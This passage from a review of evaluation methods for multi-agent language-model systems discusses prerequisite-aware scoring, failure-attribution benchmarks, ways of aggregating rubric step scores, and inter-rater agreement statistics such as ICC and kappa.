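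Even when raters score each step on its own terms, the steps aren't fully independent. VAFPS passes on a coach's tip to choose a "loose" problem, one that will produce many solutions. A model team that chooses such a problem may score higher in step 3 than one that chooses a narrow problem, without being any better at finding solutions. Researchers could avoid this by giving every system the same problem statement before step 3. Wang and colleagues instead let each system continue from its own answers, which is closer to how people would use a model team but makes differences in step 3 scores harder to interpret.

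### Software tasks with prerequisites

DevAI, a set of 55 software tasks that Zhuge and colleagues published in 2024, shows how much an early failure can matter. Its 365 requirements have prerequisites. For example, a requirement to display results may depend on earlier ones to load the data and build a model.

In one task, the user wants images with hidden text, made by following the instructions in a blog post. The system must set up the program from the blog post, produce 1080p images and save them in a particular folder, and make images that hide the word "FUTURE". Each of these three requirements depends on the one before it.

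From the three evaluators' judgments, Zhuge and colleagues calculated the share of requirements met in two ways, first ignoring the prerequisites and then taking them into account:

| System | Ignoring prerequisites | Counting prerequisites |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 22.13% | 6.55% |
| GPT-Pilot | 44.80% | 28.96% |
| OpenHands | 42.89% | 28.68% |

The percentages that ignore prerequisites measure how much of what the user asked for appears somewhere in the result, which is useful to a programmer who intends to finish the job by hand. The percentages that count prerequisites measure how much of the work rests on earlier steps that also succeeded. Someone who just wants working software would look at the number of tasks completed in full.

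All three systems lost between 14 and 16 percentage points when prerequisites counted. This was about a third of the credit for GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, but 70 percent for MetaGPT. MetaGPT scored about half as high as the other two when prerequisites were ignored, and less than a quarter as high when they counted. Evidently, much of what it got right depended on earlier steps it had failed. A difference this large between scoring methods could easily change which of two newer systems looks better.

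Counting prerequisites amounts to the strictest possible cap, because work that follows a failure gets no credit. The result therefore depends on which requirements the designers chose to link. In the hidden-text task, a system might hide "FUTURE" perfectly well in an image whose resolution is too low. It would fail the resolution requirement and also get no credit for the hidden word, even though a word can be hidden in a low-resolution image. Some links are unavoidable, since a system can't display results that don't exist, but the task's designers chose this one.

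### How far the scoring covers the process

Wang and colleagues call their evaluation "process-oriented" and contrast it with seven "result-oriented" benchmarks, in which a model produces its answer in a single step. The "process-oriented" label is fair compared with those benchmarks.

But "process" can also mean the discussion in which the team worked out each answer, which the score sheets don't cover. Evaluators in the school contest similarly score the students' booklet, not the conversation that produced it.

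This makes some scores difficult to interpret. For example, the four roles could have produced the last two rows of kimi-k2's grid by arguing about every number and concluding that the algae farm on a ferry was the worst solution in every respect. But the score would be the same if the Plant had filled in the whole table at once and the two critics had approved it without looking closely.

The judges in the DevAI study had more material to examine, including the files each system had produced, the system's own source code and a record of its actions. They used this material to decide whether the software met each requirement, but did not score the record itself. Someone would have to read TeamLLM's trace to find out whether the Monitor Evaluator ever caught a contradiction in the Plant's ideas, and whether the Co-Ordinator took any notice.

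## Judging the discussion: which agent or step went wrong

People who read traces usually start from a failure and work back to its source. This is called failure attribution, and it means naming the agent responsible and the step where the run went wrong. In failure attribution, a step is one turn by one agent, which is much smaller than any of the six steps of the TeamLLM task. The aim is mostly practical, because an engineer can see from a low score that a team needs work, but not whose instructions to rewrite.

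### One culprit and one step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for failure attribution in model teams. It contains 184 failed traces from 127 teams that were trying to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web or working through files.

Zhang and colleagues call an error in a failed run "decisive" if the team would have succeeded had a correct action replaced the faulty one. In this hypothetical rerun, everything before the replaced action stays the same, and everything after it changes in response. If several errors pass this test, only the earliest counts as decisive.

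Three experts in AI agents labelled the traces. Each took a third of them and named one agent, one step and a reason for every failure. They also marked the labels they were unsure of, which made up 15 to 30 percent of each expert's labels. All three then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, rather than taking a majority vote. Finally, each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed and relabelled the traces where they found a problem.

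The work took 84 hours in total, or just under half an hour per trace. Much of it was investigation. If an agent had failed to find a fact online, the expert had to visit the same websites to check whether the fact was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

The procedure produces one answer per trace, which makes it easy to test whether software can find the same answer. But one person first assigned each confident label, and whoever checked it could see that choice. The three experts never labelled the whole collection independently, so their final consensus doesn't show how often they would have picked the same step on their own.

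### The rule decides who gets the blame

Annotators (people who label traces) can also disagree because they follow different rules. In the island team, the writer ignored the critic's warning about medicines. Suppose the proposer had originally suggested the loss of income. The trace would then contain three messages, one from each agent.

Under the Who&When rule, the proposer is at fault because its suggestion was the earliest error whose correction would have saved the plan.

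*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for its benchmark of 220 failed traces. The decisive mistake is the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, and a mistake doesn't count as decisive while a later agent still has the job of catching it. By this standard the writer is at fault, because it had the critic's warning and was responsible for the final choice. The critic would be at fault if it had missed the problem.

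*CoLFA* (2026) reports how annotators of LongRCA, another collection of failed traces, assign blame when one agent instructs another. They blame the agent that gave the instruction if the instruction already contained the error, and the recipient if the recipient departed from a sound instruction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the "origin" of a failure, the earliest deviation that led to it, from the decisive step, and notes that the two may not coincide.

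All of these rules are defensible. An engineer could fix the island team by giving the proposer better instructions or by telling the writer to answer every objection. But a statistic such as "the proposer caused 40 percent of failures" means very little unless readers know the rule for assigning blame.

Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute 21 percent or more of the Who&When failures, because the traces record what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read. If the software never passed the critic's warning to the writer, the writer did nothing wrong, but a record of the three messages would look the same whether or not the writer received the warning.

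### When annotators see different mistakes

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) objects to the premise that each failure has one decisive step. The paper argues that a team can often reach its goal by several routes, and that annotators judge a step by the route they think the team should have taken.

In their example, one analyst expects the team to search the web first, while another thinks it is fine to start by writing code. If the team starts with code and gets a wrong answer, the first analyst places the failure at that step. The second has to look for a later error, such as a bug in the code or a result that nobody checked. Both have read the trace correctly, so reading it more carefully wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

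To see how common this is, In and colleagues built MP-Bench from 289 traces. They recruited three annotators with five to more than ten years of experience in AI, and screened them with a technical interview and a set of test traces. Each annotator worked alone through every trace and decided whether each step had contributed to the failure. For each faulty step, they explained why it was faulty and what the agent should have done instead. This took about 346 hours.

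In and colleagues combine these labels into a consensus rate, the share of annotators who marked a step as faulty. Suppose one annotator marks steps 1 and 3, another marks 1 and 2, and a third marks 1, 3 and 4. An engineer would start with step 1, which has a consensus rate of 100 percent, compared with 67 percent for step 3 and 33 percent each for steps 2 and 4.

Full agreement was uncommon. Of the steps that at least one annotator marked, all three marked 16.2 percent, two marked 27.8 percent, and only one marked 56.1 percent. In and colleagues report that pairs of annotators differed in up to about 60 percent of cases. If a "case" is a step that at least one annotator marked, the shares above imply that pairs differed in about 56 percent of cases on average.

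In and colleagues attribute these differences to perspective, but some of them may just reflect strictness. The annotators could mark as many steps as they liked, so one who marked every clumsy search would produce a lot of steps that nobody else had marked. Two annotators could also agree on the worst mistake and still differ on the small ones. People asked for a single decisive step therefore wouldn't necessarily disagree 60 percent of the time.

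The benchmark also contains some steps that all three annotators judged faulty, whatever route each had in mind. In and colleagues call these "perspective-invariant" failures and recommend fixing them first. So blame isn't simply a matter of taste, but a benchmark that allows one answer per trace doesn't show which of its answers everybody would accept.

### Agreement before discussion

Two other groups measured agreement before their annotators had discussed anything, and both found more of it.

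Chen and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for experts' agreement on which agent went wrong and 0.64 for which step. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement is probably higher on the agent because two people can blame the same agent but choose different turns. The experts then reviewed the uncertain cases together and settled them by consensus.

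In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed traces from three systems for building model teams. Three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds independently chose the earliest point in each trace that the evidence supported and that somebody could act on. All three chose exactly the same point in 73.88 percent of the traces, and at least two did in 95.90 percent. A fourth annotator made the final decision and could overrule the others.

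That agreement looks far better than MP-Bench's, but the annotators had different tasks. Luan and colleagues asked for one point per trace, gave everyone the same guidance on choosing it, and had them practise on examples with reference labels. For MP-Bench, In and colleagues asked for every faulty step and deliberately gave no guidance on what a correct run looks like. A shared rule such as "choose the earliest actionable point" will increase agreement even where the failure has several plausible sources. It is useful to know that people can learn to apply the rule consistently, but their agreement can't show that the point they chose caused the failure.

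### Testing blame by running the task again

An annotator who names a decisive step is guessing how the run would have gone without the mistake. With enough computing power, researchers can check part of this guess.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) took a failed run of a single coding agent, restored the files and conversation exactly as they had been after a chosen step, and let the agent continue from there many times. They used automatic tests to check whether each attempt succeeded. The proportion of successes estimates the step's "prefix value", V(h), which is the agent's chance of success given its history h and the number of steps it has left.

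If the agent's chance of success falls after a step, that step set the agent back. Suppose an agent solves a task in 60 percent of fresh attempts. In one failed run, its chance is still 60 percent after the first step, then 50 percent after the second, 10 percent after the third and zero after the fourth. The third step accounts for 40 of the 60 points lost, so it bears two thirds of the responsibility. Shen and colleagues call this a cliff, because a single step accounts for at least half of the loss. If the chance had instead fallen from 60 percent to 45, 30, 15 and zero, each step would account for a quarter of the loss, which they call erosion.

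Of 47 failed runs, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion, in which no single step deserved most of the blame. This is a problem for any procedure that requires annotators to name a single step at fault.

The damaging steps also tended to look harmless. In one run, the agent searched some files and then focused on the wrong part of the program. It succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts started from just before the search and in none of 32 started from just after. In about four in five of the steps with the largest drop in success rate, the agent only read something, and it changed code in very few of them.

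Shen and colleagues asked a person with a software-engineering background to read 30 of the failed runs, mixed with 10 successful ones, without knowing which were which. The annotator marked a mistake in 23 of the failures and in only one of the successes, so they were fairly good at telling that something was wrong but much worse at finding where. Only 2 of the 23 labels fell where the chance of success dropped most, and 10 came after the "point of no return", where the researchers were already confident that the chance was below 15 percent. The researchers also measured the chance of success just before and after ten of the labelled steps, and at five it hadn't dropped.

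One annotator and ten measured labels are not much evidence. A step can also be a mistake without lowering the prefix value. If an agent makes the same mistake in nearly every attempt, its chance of success is already low before the mistake happens, so the mistake barely lowers it further. An engineer would still want to know about it. Prefix values show where a run went worse than the agent's usual runs, whereas an annotator compares the agent with somebody competent.

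The method also requires an average of 331 attempts for each failed run, which was practical only because software marked them. At the pace of TeamLLM's raters, one person would need around 140 to 165 hours to mark the attempts for a single failed plan.

Luan and colleagues tried a test on model teams that takes fewer resources. They replayed the recorded messages up to a suspicious point, asked for a corrected action there, and let the team continue. One correction per failed run repaired 108 of the 536 failures. Restarting the whole task, with up to three attempts, repaired at most 37. Replaying the earlier messages matters because a team that starts again may avoid the mistake by luck, and its success then doesn't show what went wrong the first time. Still, about four in five failures remained after the correction. In those cases the researchers may have picked the wrong point, or the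 team may have received a poor correction or made a new mistake afterwards.

### Labels for how the agents worked together

Naming the agent and step at fault locates a failure but doesn't describe it. To describe failures, many researchers borrow from MAST, a list of failure types that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Six experts read 150 traces without a preset list of faults and identified 14 failure types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result.

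Withholding information is one type of misalignment. In Cemri and colleagues' example, a "phone agent" knows the required username format but doesn't tell the supervisor. The supervisor doesn't ask, and the login keeps failing. An annotator looking for one agent to blame would have to choose between them, although either could have prevented the failure with one sentence.

Three annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 with this list after three rounds of labelling five traces, discussing their differences and rewriting the definitions. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. On systems that were not used to draw up the list, kappa was 0.79. Both figures are high, but people who helped write a definition probably agree about it more than people who have only read it.

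The list reflects the teams the experts studied, in which all the agents shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failure types that MAST lacks, for agents that serve different people and hold private information. For example, an agent may never discover that another agent has the ability it needs.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, look for missing teamwork in a more controlled setting. They give two copies of a model half of a puzzle each and compare their score with that of one copy that sees the whole puzzle. The difference is the "tax". They then label every conversation between the two copies for four things:

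- Grounding: every claim comes from information that one of the agents was given.
- Querying: at least one agent asks the other for a specific fact.
- Integration: the agents put their information together in writing before they commit to an answer.
- Re-derivation: the agent that receives an answer works it out again before accepting it.

In one conversation, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to plan a route across a street map, and only the second copy could see the walls. It swapped rows and columns when it listed them, so most were in the wrong place. The first copy corrected some other coordinates but couldn't check the list of walls because its own map showed none. The agents asked questions, combined their maps and checked the route step by step, so this was good teamwork on three of the four counts, but the route was wrong because they planned it around misplaced walls.

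A language model did most of the labelling, and four experts relabelled 100 conversations without seeing its labels. The experts' kappa was 0.69 for integration, 0.65 for querying, 0.57 for re-derivation and 0.40 for grounding. Sun and colleagues explain that grounding requires an annotator to spot every invented value in a long transcript and decide how small an error should count. The low kappa for grounding matters because an early invented value, like the misplaced walls, can spoil everything that follows.

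The four stages are also hard to separate as causes. At least two were missing in 67 percent of failed conversations. To test their influence, Sun and colleagues added an instruction for each stage to the models' prompts, which closed about 38 percent of the gap. Removing only the re-derivation instruction reduced this to about 10 percent, while removing only the integration instruction left it at 36 percent, even though missing integration had been the best single predictor of the gap. The margins of error are wide, at 13 to 15 percentage points, but the fault that best predicts failure may not be the one most worth fixing.

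### Errors in successful discussions

Most of this research uses only failed runs, which makes it easy to mistake an ordinary error for the cause of a failure. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared failed discussions with successful ones in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*.

They began with 3,211 failed discussions and built a list of error types from them, largely with the help of language models. To check the list, three annotators read 200 of the discussions and first described what had gone wrong in their own words, which was sensible because a list of faults can prompt people to find them. Of the errors they described, 93.4 percent matched one of the detailed types. The annotators then saw the list and applied every label they thought fitted. The overlap between their labels was 0.73 for detailed types and 0.82 for broad ones, where 1 would mean they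 had chosen the same labels.

Pitre and colleagues then had a language model label 500 successful discussions without telling it how they had ended. It found at least one error in 91.2 percent of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed discussions, at 35 percent. The two groups differed much more in whether the agents got past their errors. Agents stuck with a wrong view of the problem in 60 percent of the failures and 8 percent of the successes, and agreed too early in 71 percent of the failures and 20 percent of the successes.

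This contrast is partly true almost by definition, since a group that ends with the wrong answer has not recovered. But the finding about reasoning errors makes it harder to assign blame, because a bad inference in a failed trace may well be an error that successful teams make just as often.

### Rating teamwork as a skill

The labels so far mostly record faults. A rubric could instead give points for handling a disagreement well. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 188 people aged 18 to 25, who worked with AI teammates in 30-minute conversations. Two raters with a background in education scored the people, not the models, for conflict resolution and project management. They gave each turn and each whole conversation a score from 1 to 4, or recorded that there wasn't enough evidence to judge.

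The raters found this hard. Even after several rounds of practice and comparison, their agreement (kappa) on whole conversations was between 0.45 and 0.64, depending on the skill and on whether they were deciding what score to give or whether there was enough evidence to give one.

A discussion may not contain enough evidence to score a skill. If a group gets on well, for example, nobody has a chance to resolve a conflict. Globerson and colleagues addressed this by having one language model control all the AI teammates, so that it could start an argument and keep it going until the participant responded. With this method, 85 percent of conversations contained enough evidence to score conflict resolution, significantly more than when the teammates acted independently.

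Raters of a model team would face the same difficulty. If the Plant's drafts contain no contradictions, they can't tell from the trace whether the Monitor Evaluator would have caught one. Researchers could insert a contradiction into a draft and see how the other roles respond. They would then know where the fault was, and the raters would only have to judge the response.

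## Adding step scores into one total

A rater in the TeamLLM study ends up with six step scores for each response, and the study's overall results come from adding them together. This is a weighted sum. If s is the share of a step's points that a response earned, and w is the step's maximum score, then

Total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅ + w₆s₆

### Maximum scores act as weights

The rubric determines the weights in this formula. In the rubric that Wang and colleagues use, listing challenges and listing solutions together make up 52 percent of the 186 points, and ranking the solutions makes up 2.7 percent.

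Much of that 52 percent results from the answer format. A team can list eight ideas in each of the two steps, and each idea can earn six points. If the instructions asked for four ideas per step instead, the two steps would account for 48 of 138 points, or 35 percent, even if everyone still considered ideas just as important.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indexes that rank countries, explains that the weights in a sum are trade-offs, although people usually read them as measures of importance. In TeamLLM, a team that scores zero for its grid in step 5 loses five points, but it can more than make up for that with one more good solution in step 3, which can earn six points.

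A step's influence on a ranking also depends on how much its scores vary. If every system scored 22 out of 30 in step 2, the step would add 22 points to every total and leave the order unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that models differed very little in step 2, so the step probably affects the ranking less than its 16 percent share suggests.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, illustrate this with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and office work. Suppose the three scores are unrelated, but publications have a variance (a measure of spread) of 7 and the others a variance of 1. Publications then account for 7/9 of the variance in the total, and the others for 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for the others, but its own formula gives 1/9.)

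Giving teaching, office work and publications the same spread doesn't solve the problem if some of them rise and fall together. If teaching and office work have a correlation of 0.7, each has a squared correlation of 0.66 with the total, compared with 0.23 for publications. A professor could fairly complain that research hardly counts. The same may apply to steps 1 and 3 of TeamLLM, which use the same four measures. A model that invents good challenges probably invents good solutions too, so the two steps together may account for more than 52 percent of the influence on the ranking.

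### Two raters with almost the same total

The published microplastics example shows how much can disappear in the addition. These are the scores that raters H01 and H02 gave kimi-k2's team:

| Step | Maximum | H01 | H02 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Challenges | 48 | 24 | 28 | 4 |
| 2. Underlying problem | 30 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 3. Solutions | 48 | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| 4. Criteria | 20 | 11 | 13 | 2 |
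| 5. Ranking | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Action plan | 35 | 25 | 18 | 7 |
| Total | 186 | 116 | 117 | 1 |

H01's and H02's totals differ by one point, but the gaps between their step scores add up to 15 points. H02 gave higher scores in steps 1, 3 and 4, and H01's higher score in step 6 offset nearly all of that difference.

The same thing happens within steps. In step 3, H01 gave the divers with smart goggles 0 for originality and H02 gave them 2, but H01 scored the algae and the manta rays higher than H02 did. Over the whole score sheet, the differences between individual scores add up to 21 points.

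The team's result for this scenario is the average of the two raters' totals, 116.5, and either total alone would have given nearly the same figure. But an engineer who wanted to improve the weakest step would pick a different one depending on which rater's scores they used. H01 gave the lowest share of available points to the list of challenges (50 percent), while H02 gave the lowest share to the action plan (51 percent).

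The close match between the totals also depends on the weights. If step 6 counted double, H01's total would be 141 and H02's would be 135.

### How strengths offset a failure

Llama 4 Scout got the ranking step right in only 4 of its 30 responses. In a scenario about self-driving cars in Istanbul, for example, it gave several solutions a 9 on a scale that should have stopped at 8. Two solutions tied for first with 37 points, and it declared one of them the winner without saying why.

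Llama 4 Scout averaged between 1.8 and 1.95 out of 5 on the step, depending on the condition, so it lost about three points per response, less than 2 percent of the total. Perfect grids would have raised its team's average from 109.45 to less than 113, still the lowest of the ten teams. A stronger model could fail at ranking just as often and its total would barely drop. The five-point maximum understates the step's importance, because the step determines which solution the team develops in step 6.

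A mistake in the grid doesn't always change the winner, though. If kimi-k2's team had used each number once in its faulty column on risk to species, keeping the same order, the nanosponges would have scored 8 instead of 7 and the goggles 7 instead of 6. The nanosponges would still have won, 35 to 33.

Another weakness of adding up ranks is that a solution with no chance of winning can affect which one wins. In an example from the OECD handbook, four countries are ranked on seven measures. Country *a* comes first with 13 points, followed by *b* with 12, *c* with 11 and *d* with 6. If *d* is removed and the others are ranked again, *c* wins with 8 points, *b* has 7 and *a* comes last with 6. Removing the rejected satellite scans from kimi-k2's repaired grid does not change the winner, as the nanosponges still beat the goggles by 31 to 29.

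### Five rules for the same scores

Researchers can combine step scores in other ways, and the choice can reverse the order of two systems. For example, system A might be very good at listing ideas but poor at choosing between them, while system B is fairly good at everything. With TeamLLM's maximum scores, A would earn 42, 18, 42, 10, 1 and 21 points in the six steps, and B would earn 30, 21, 30, 14, 4 and 28.

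| Rule | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of points | 134 | 127 | A |
| Equal weight for every step | 60.8% | 70.8% | B |
| At least half marks in every step, then the sum | Fails step 5 | 127 | B |
| Product of the six shares (sixth root) | 55.0% | 70.5% | B |
| Full marks in every step | Fails | Fails | Neither |

Summing step scores suits steps that are useful on their own, such as a list of ideas that people will read even if the plan fails. It also works well with imperfect ratings, because one rater's harsh score for a step has a limited effect on the total. Medical educators call this method compensatory scoring, as opposed to conjunctive scoring, in which a candidate has to pass every part. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* reports that educators often strongly favour conjunctive scoring, although compensatory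 scoring tends to give more consistent results.

**Equal step weights** keep a step from dominating the total just because its answer has more parts. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents doing professional work, averages its six fields equally on the reasoning that an agent should be competent in all of them. Human resources, with 11 tasks, therefore counts as much as procurement and operations, with 23. But equal weights are still a judgment about value. In TeamLLM, they would make one point in the ranking step worth as much as 9.6 points in step 1, which seems like a lot for filling in a grid correctly.

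**A minimum for every step** makes more sense when each step depends on the one before. Gilda and Gilda (2026) argue in *Position* that the weakest quality in a chain of dependent qualities limits the whole, so they favour taking the lowest score in such cases instead of the average. In their example, a model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factuality. The average of 0.79 looks respectable even though the model gets its facts wrong.

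They also ranked 54 models on a public leaderboard, once by average score and once by lowest score, and the two top fives had no model in common. Differences between the tests' scales weaken this as evidence against averaging. The lowest scores included some of around 0.26 on a translation test that uses BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation and can give even good translations a low score. Ranking by lowest score may therefore largely rank models on whichever test has the harshest scale.

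A minimum can also be too strict. Gilda and Gilda acknowledge the objection that a model could excel in nine areas out of ten and get no credit. They reply that researchers can choose a rule between the average and the minimum, provided they say which. The choice of rule made a large difference in *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, in which 13 trainee surgeons worked through eight simulated stations. Nine passed on their overall score, and the same number passed when they also had to pass half the stations, but only one passed all eight.

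Scoring errors account for some of this strictness. If a competent system has a 95 percent chance of getting a passing score on each of six steps, and the errors are independent, it has only a 74 percent chance of passing all six.

**A product** is a compromise, since it lets strengths offset weaknesses but a very low score still reduces the total sharply. The OECD handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one that scores 6 on all four measures. Both average 6, but multiplying the scores and taking the fourth root gives 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second. Raising one of the 1s to a 2 would improve the first country's result by 19 percent, while raising a 6 to a 7 would improve the second's by only 4 percent, so countries have a reason to work on their weaknesses.

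The United Nations made this change in 2010 to its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the aim was to stop treating the three as perfect substitutes. Critics disliked the consequences, and NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) showed that applying the new rule to the same data substantially lowered the scores of many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa.

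The main problem with multiplying step scores for language models is that one failed grid with a score of 0 would reduce the whole response to 0, however good the rest was. Even when no score is zero, the weights can change which response wins. In the invented example, B wins under the product partly because all six steps count equally. With TeamLLM's weights in the product, A stays ahead by 69.4 to 67.9 percent.

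**All-or-nothing success** fits tasks where partly finished work is useless or dangerous. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 tasks for coding agents, passes an attempt only if it meets every crucial criterion. It also scores partial progress, but the leaderboard reports the pass rate. *ShellBench* (2026) requires an agent to meet all correctness and safety criteria, so careful work elsewhere can't compensate for a harmful action.

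However, a pass rate doesn't show how close failed attempts came to passing. On *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, the best agent met 81 percent of the criteria on average, and it met most of them even on tasks it failed. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on PowerPoint tasks, uses a mixed rule that distinguishes critical from non-critical checks and gives partial credit. For example, an agent can earn some credit for adding the right circle to a diagram even if it puts the circle in the wrong place.

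All-or-nothing scoring also needs a sensible definition of success, which open-ended work rarely has. The highest score in Wang and colleagues' main results is 156 out of 186, so every team and every model working alone would fail if success required full marks. A lower pass mark would fix that, but someone would have to justify it for each step.

Real systems can also change places. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *FinFIRST*, tested 15 systems on 123 financial research tasks. A language model judged whether each answer met a list of criteria, and the researchers combined the same judgments in three ways:

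| System | Share of criteria met | Share of weighted points | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 84.45% | 80.83% | 59.35% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.31% | 81.23% | 61.79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.59% | 87.61% | 69.11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.45% | 85.92% | 71.54% |

Kimi-K3 leads Qwen3.8-Flash if all criteria count equally, but not if the experts' weights are applied or if only complete successes count. The gaps are small and each system ran only once, so these results don't establish which is better, but a leaderboard would still rank one above the other.

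The reversal between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from missing outputs. GPT-5.6 Sol produced no valid output for six tasks and Claude Opus 5 for one, and the researchers counted these as failures. On the tasks with valid outputs, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 90.3 percent of the weighted points and Claude Opus 5 earned 88.3 percent, so GPT-5.6 Sol would lead on weighted points as well as on complete successes if only those tasks counted. How missing answers are scored can matter as much as the choice of formula.

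One task shows why partial credit and success differ so much. The agent has to calculate Meta's advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all US social media advertising revenue in 2025. If it finds every figure and adds up Meta's four quarters correctly but gets the final division wrong, it still gets 80 of the 100 points, even though the one number the user asked for is wrong.

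### More ideas or better ideas

Adding the scores also favors teams that write more ideas, because each extra idea can earn points and a blank earns none. This lowered the totals of the three TeamLLM teams that left two or three solution slots blank in step 3.

To separate quality from quantity, Wang and colleagues divided each team's originality score by its number of valid solutions, which gives the average originality per solution, from 0 to 2. They did the same for elaboration and flexibility. They base their "quantity-quality trade-off" on these averages, which were highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions.

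Psychologists have used similar ratios for people. *Beyond Cognitive Support* (2026), a study of students solving problems with AI, notes that the number of ideas strongly influences originality and flexibility scores, and adjusts for it. *Entropic Movement Complexity Reflects Subjective Creativity Rankings of Visualized Hand Motion Trajectories* also divides originality by fluency for this reason.

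But the ratio can rise without anyone having a better idea. Suppose a model working alone proposes eight solutions with originality scores of 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Its total is 8 and its ratio is 1 point per solution. A team has the same ideas but leaves out three of the weakest, which scored 1, 0 and 0, so its total is 7 and its ratio is 1.4. The team looks less creative by the total and more creative by the ratio, even though it only left out weaker ideas.

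Leaving out weak ideas probably doesn't explain all of TeamLLM's improvement, because originality per solution also rose for teams other than the three with many blanks. For teams that did leave blanks, comparing each system's best five solutions might be fairer. The systems in the invented example would then tie. This comparison would also suit the task, since only one solution goes forward to the action plan and a few poor ones do little harm.

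### Ranking the systems again

No formula can determine the right weights, but researchers can check how much their conclusions depend on them. The OECD handbook recommends recalculating an index with different weights, different ways of combining the scores and some measures left out. Its example ranks 23 countries by technological achievement using five sets of weights. Finland comes first or joint first every time, while Norway ranges from fifth to sixteenth, so a reader can trust Finland's position much more.

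Some AI researchers already do this. *FinTrace* (2026), which evaluates how agents use tools in financial tasks, found that its ranking hardly changed when it weighted groups of measures differently or used the median instead of the mean. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), the same four models ranked highest under every combined score it tried, but the order of the first three depended on the weights. That result is still useful for identifying the top four models, but it is weak evidence about which one is best.

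With two systems, it is easy to calculate the weights at which their order changes. System A beats B by 24 points in the two idea-listing steps and loses by 17 in the other four. The systems tie if the idea-listing steps are cut to 17/24 of their present weight, which lowers their share of the points from 52 percent to 43. For anyone who thinks these steps deserve a smaller share than that, B ranks higher. If one system did at least as well as the other in every step, no choice of weights could put it behind.

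The same check works on kimi-k2's grid. In the repaired version, which weights five criteria equally, the nanosponges beat the goggles by 35 to 33. The goggles scored better on cost, and if cost counted double, the two would tie at 41. The team's whole action plan therefore depended on giving cost the same weight as the other criteria.

A ranking can stay the same under every reasonable change of weights and still rest on poor criteria or poor judgments. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and judgments fixed, changed only how they were combined, and found no consistent improvement. It concluded that the design of the criteria matters more than the final arithmetic. In TeamLLM, giving the step 5 grid more weight would not make the raters check whether the grid's rankings were sensible.

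## How far raters agree, and how disagreements are settled

If two qualified raters would give the same plan very different scores, its total score depends partly on who read it. Researchers therefore usually have at least two people score the same answers, then calculate how well the scores match. There are several ways to calculate agreement, and they sometimes give very different results.

### Pearson correlation, ICC and kappa

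Suppose two raters score five plans for the island that will lose its ferry. They agree on which plans are better and by how much, but one rater always scores two points lower.

| Plan | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 6 |
| E | 10 | 8 |

The Pearson correlation measures how well two sets of scores rise and fall together. For scores x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

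r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The formula uses only each score's distance from that rater's own average. Both raters' distances are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, so the correlation is 20/20 = 1, the highest possible value. It would also be 1 if the strict rater had given every plan half the lenient rater's score.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. Let A be the variance between answers, R the variance between raters that comes from severity, and E everything else, such as one rater's special liking for plan C. The version that measures absolute agreement is

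ICC = A / (A + R + E)

In the example, A is 5, R is 2 and E is 0, so the ICC is 5/7, or 0.71. Another version of the ICC measures consistency and leaves R out of the formula, which gives 5/5 = 1. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, explain that consistency allows one rater's score to equal the other's plus a constant (y = x + c), whereas absolute agreement requires y to equal x.

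Kappa measures agreement on categories. If the pass mark is 6, the lenient rater passes four plans and the strict rater passes two. They agree on three plans out of five, or 60 percent. But two people who passed 80 and 40 percent of plans at random would also agree quite often: both would pass 32 percent and both would fail 12 percent, which makes 44 percent. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

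κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.60 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.29

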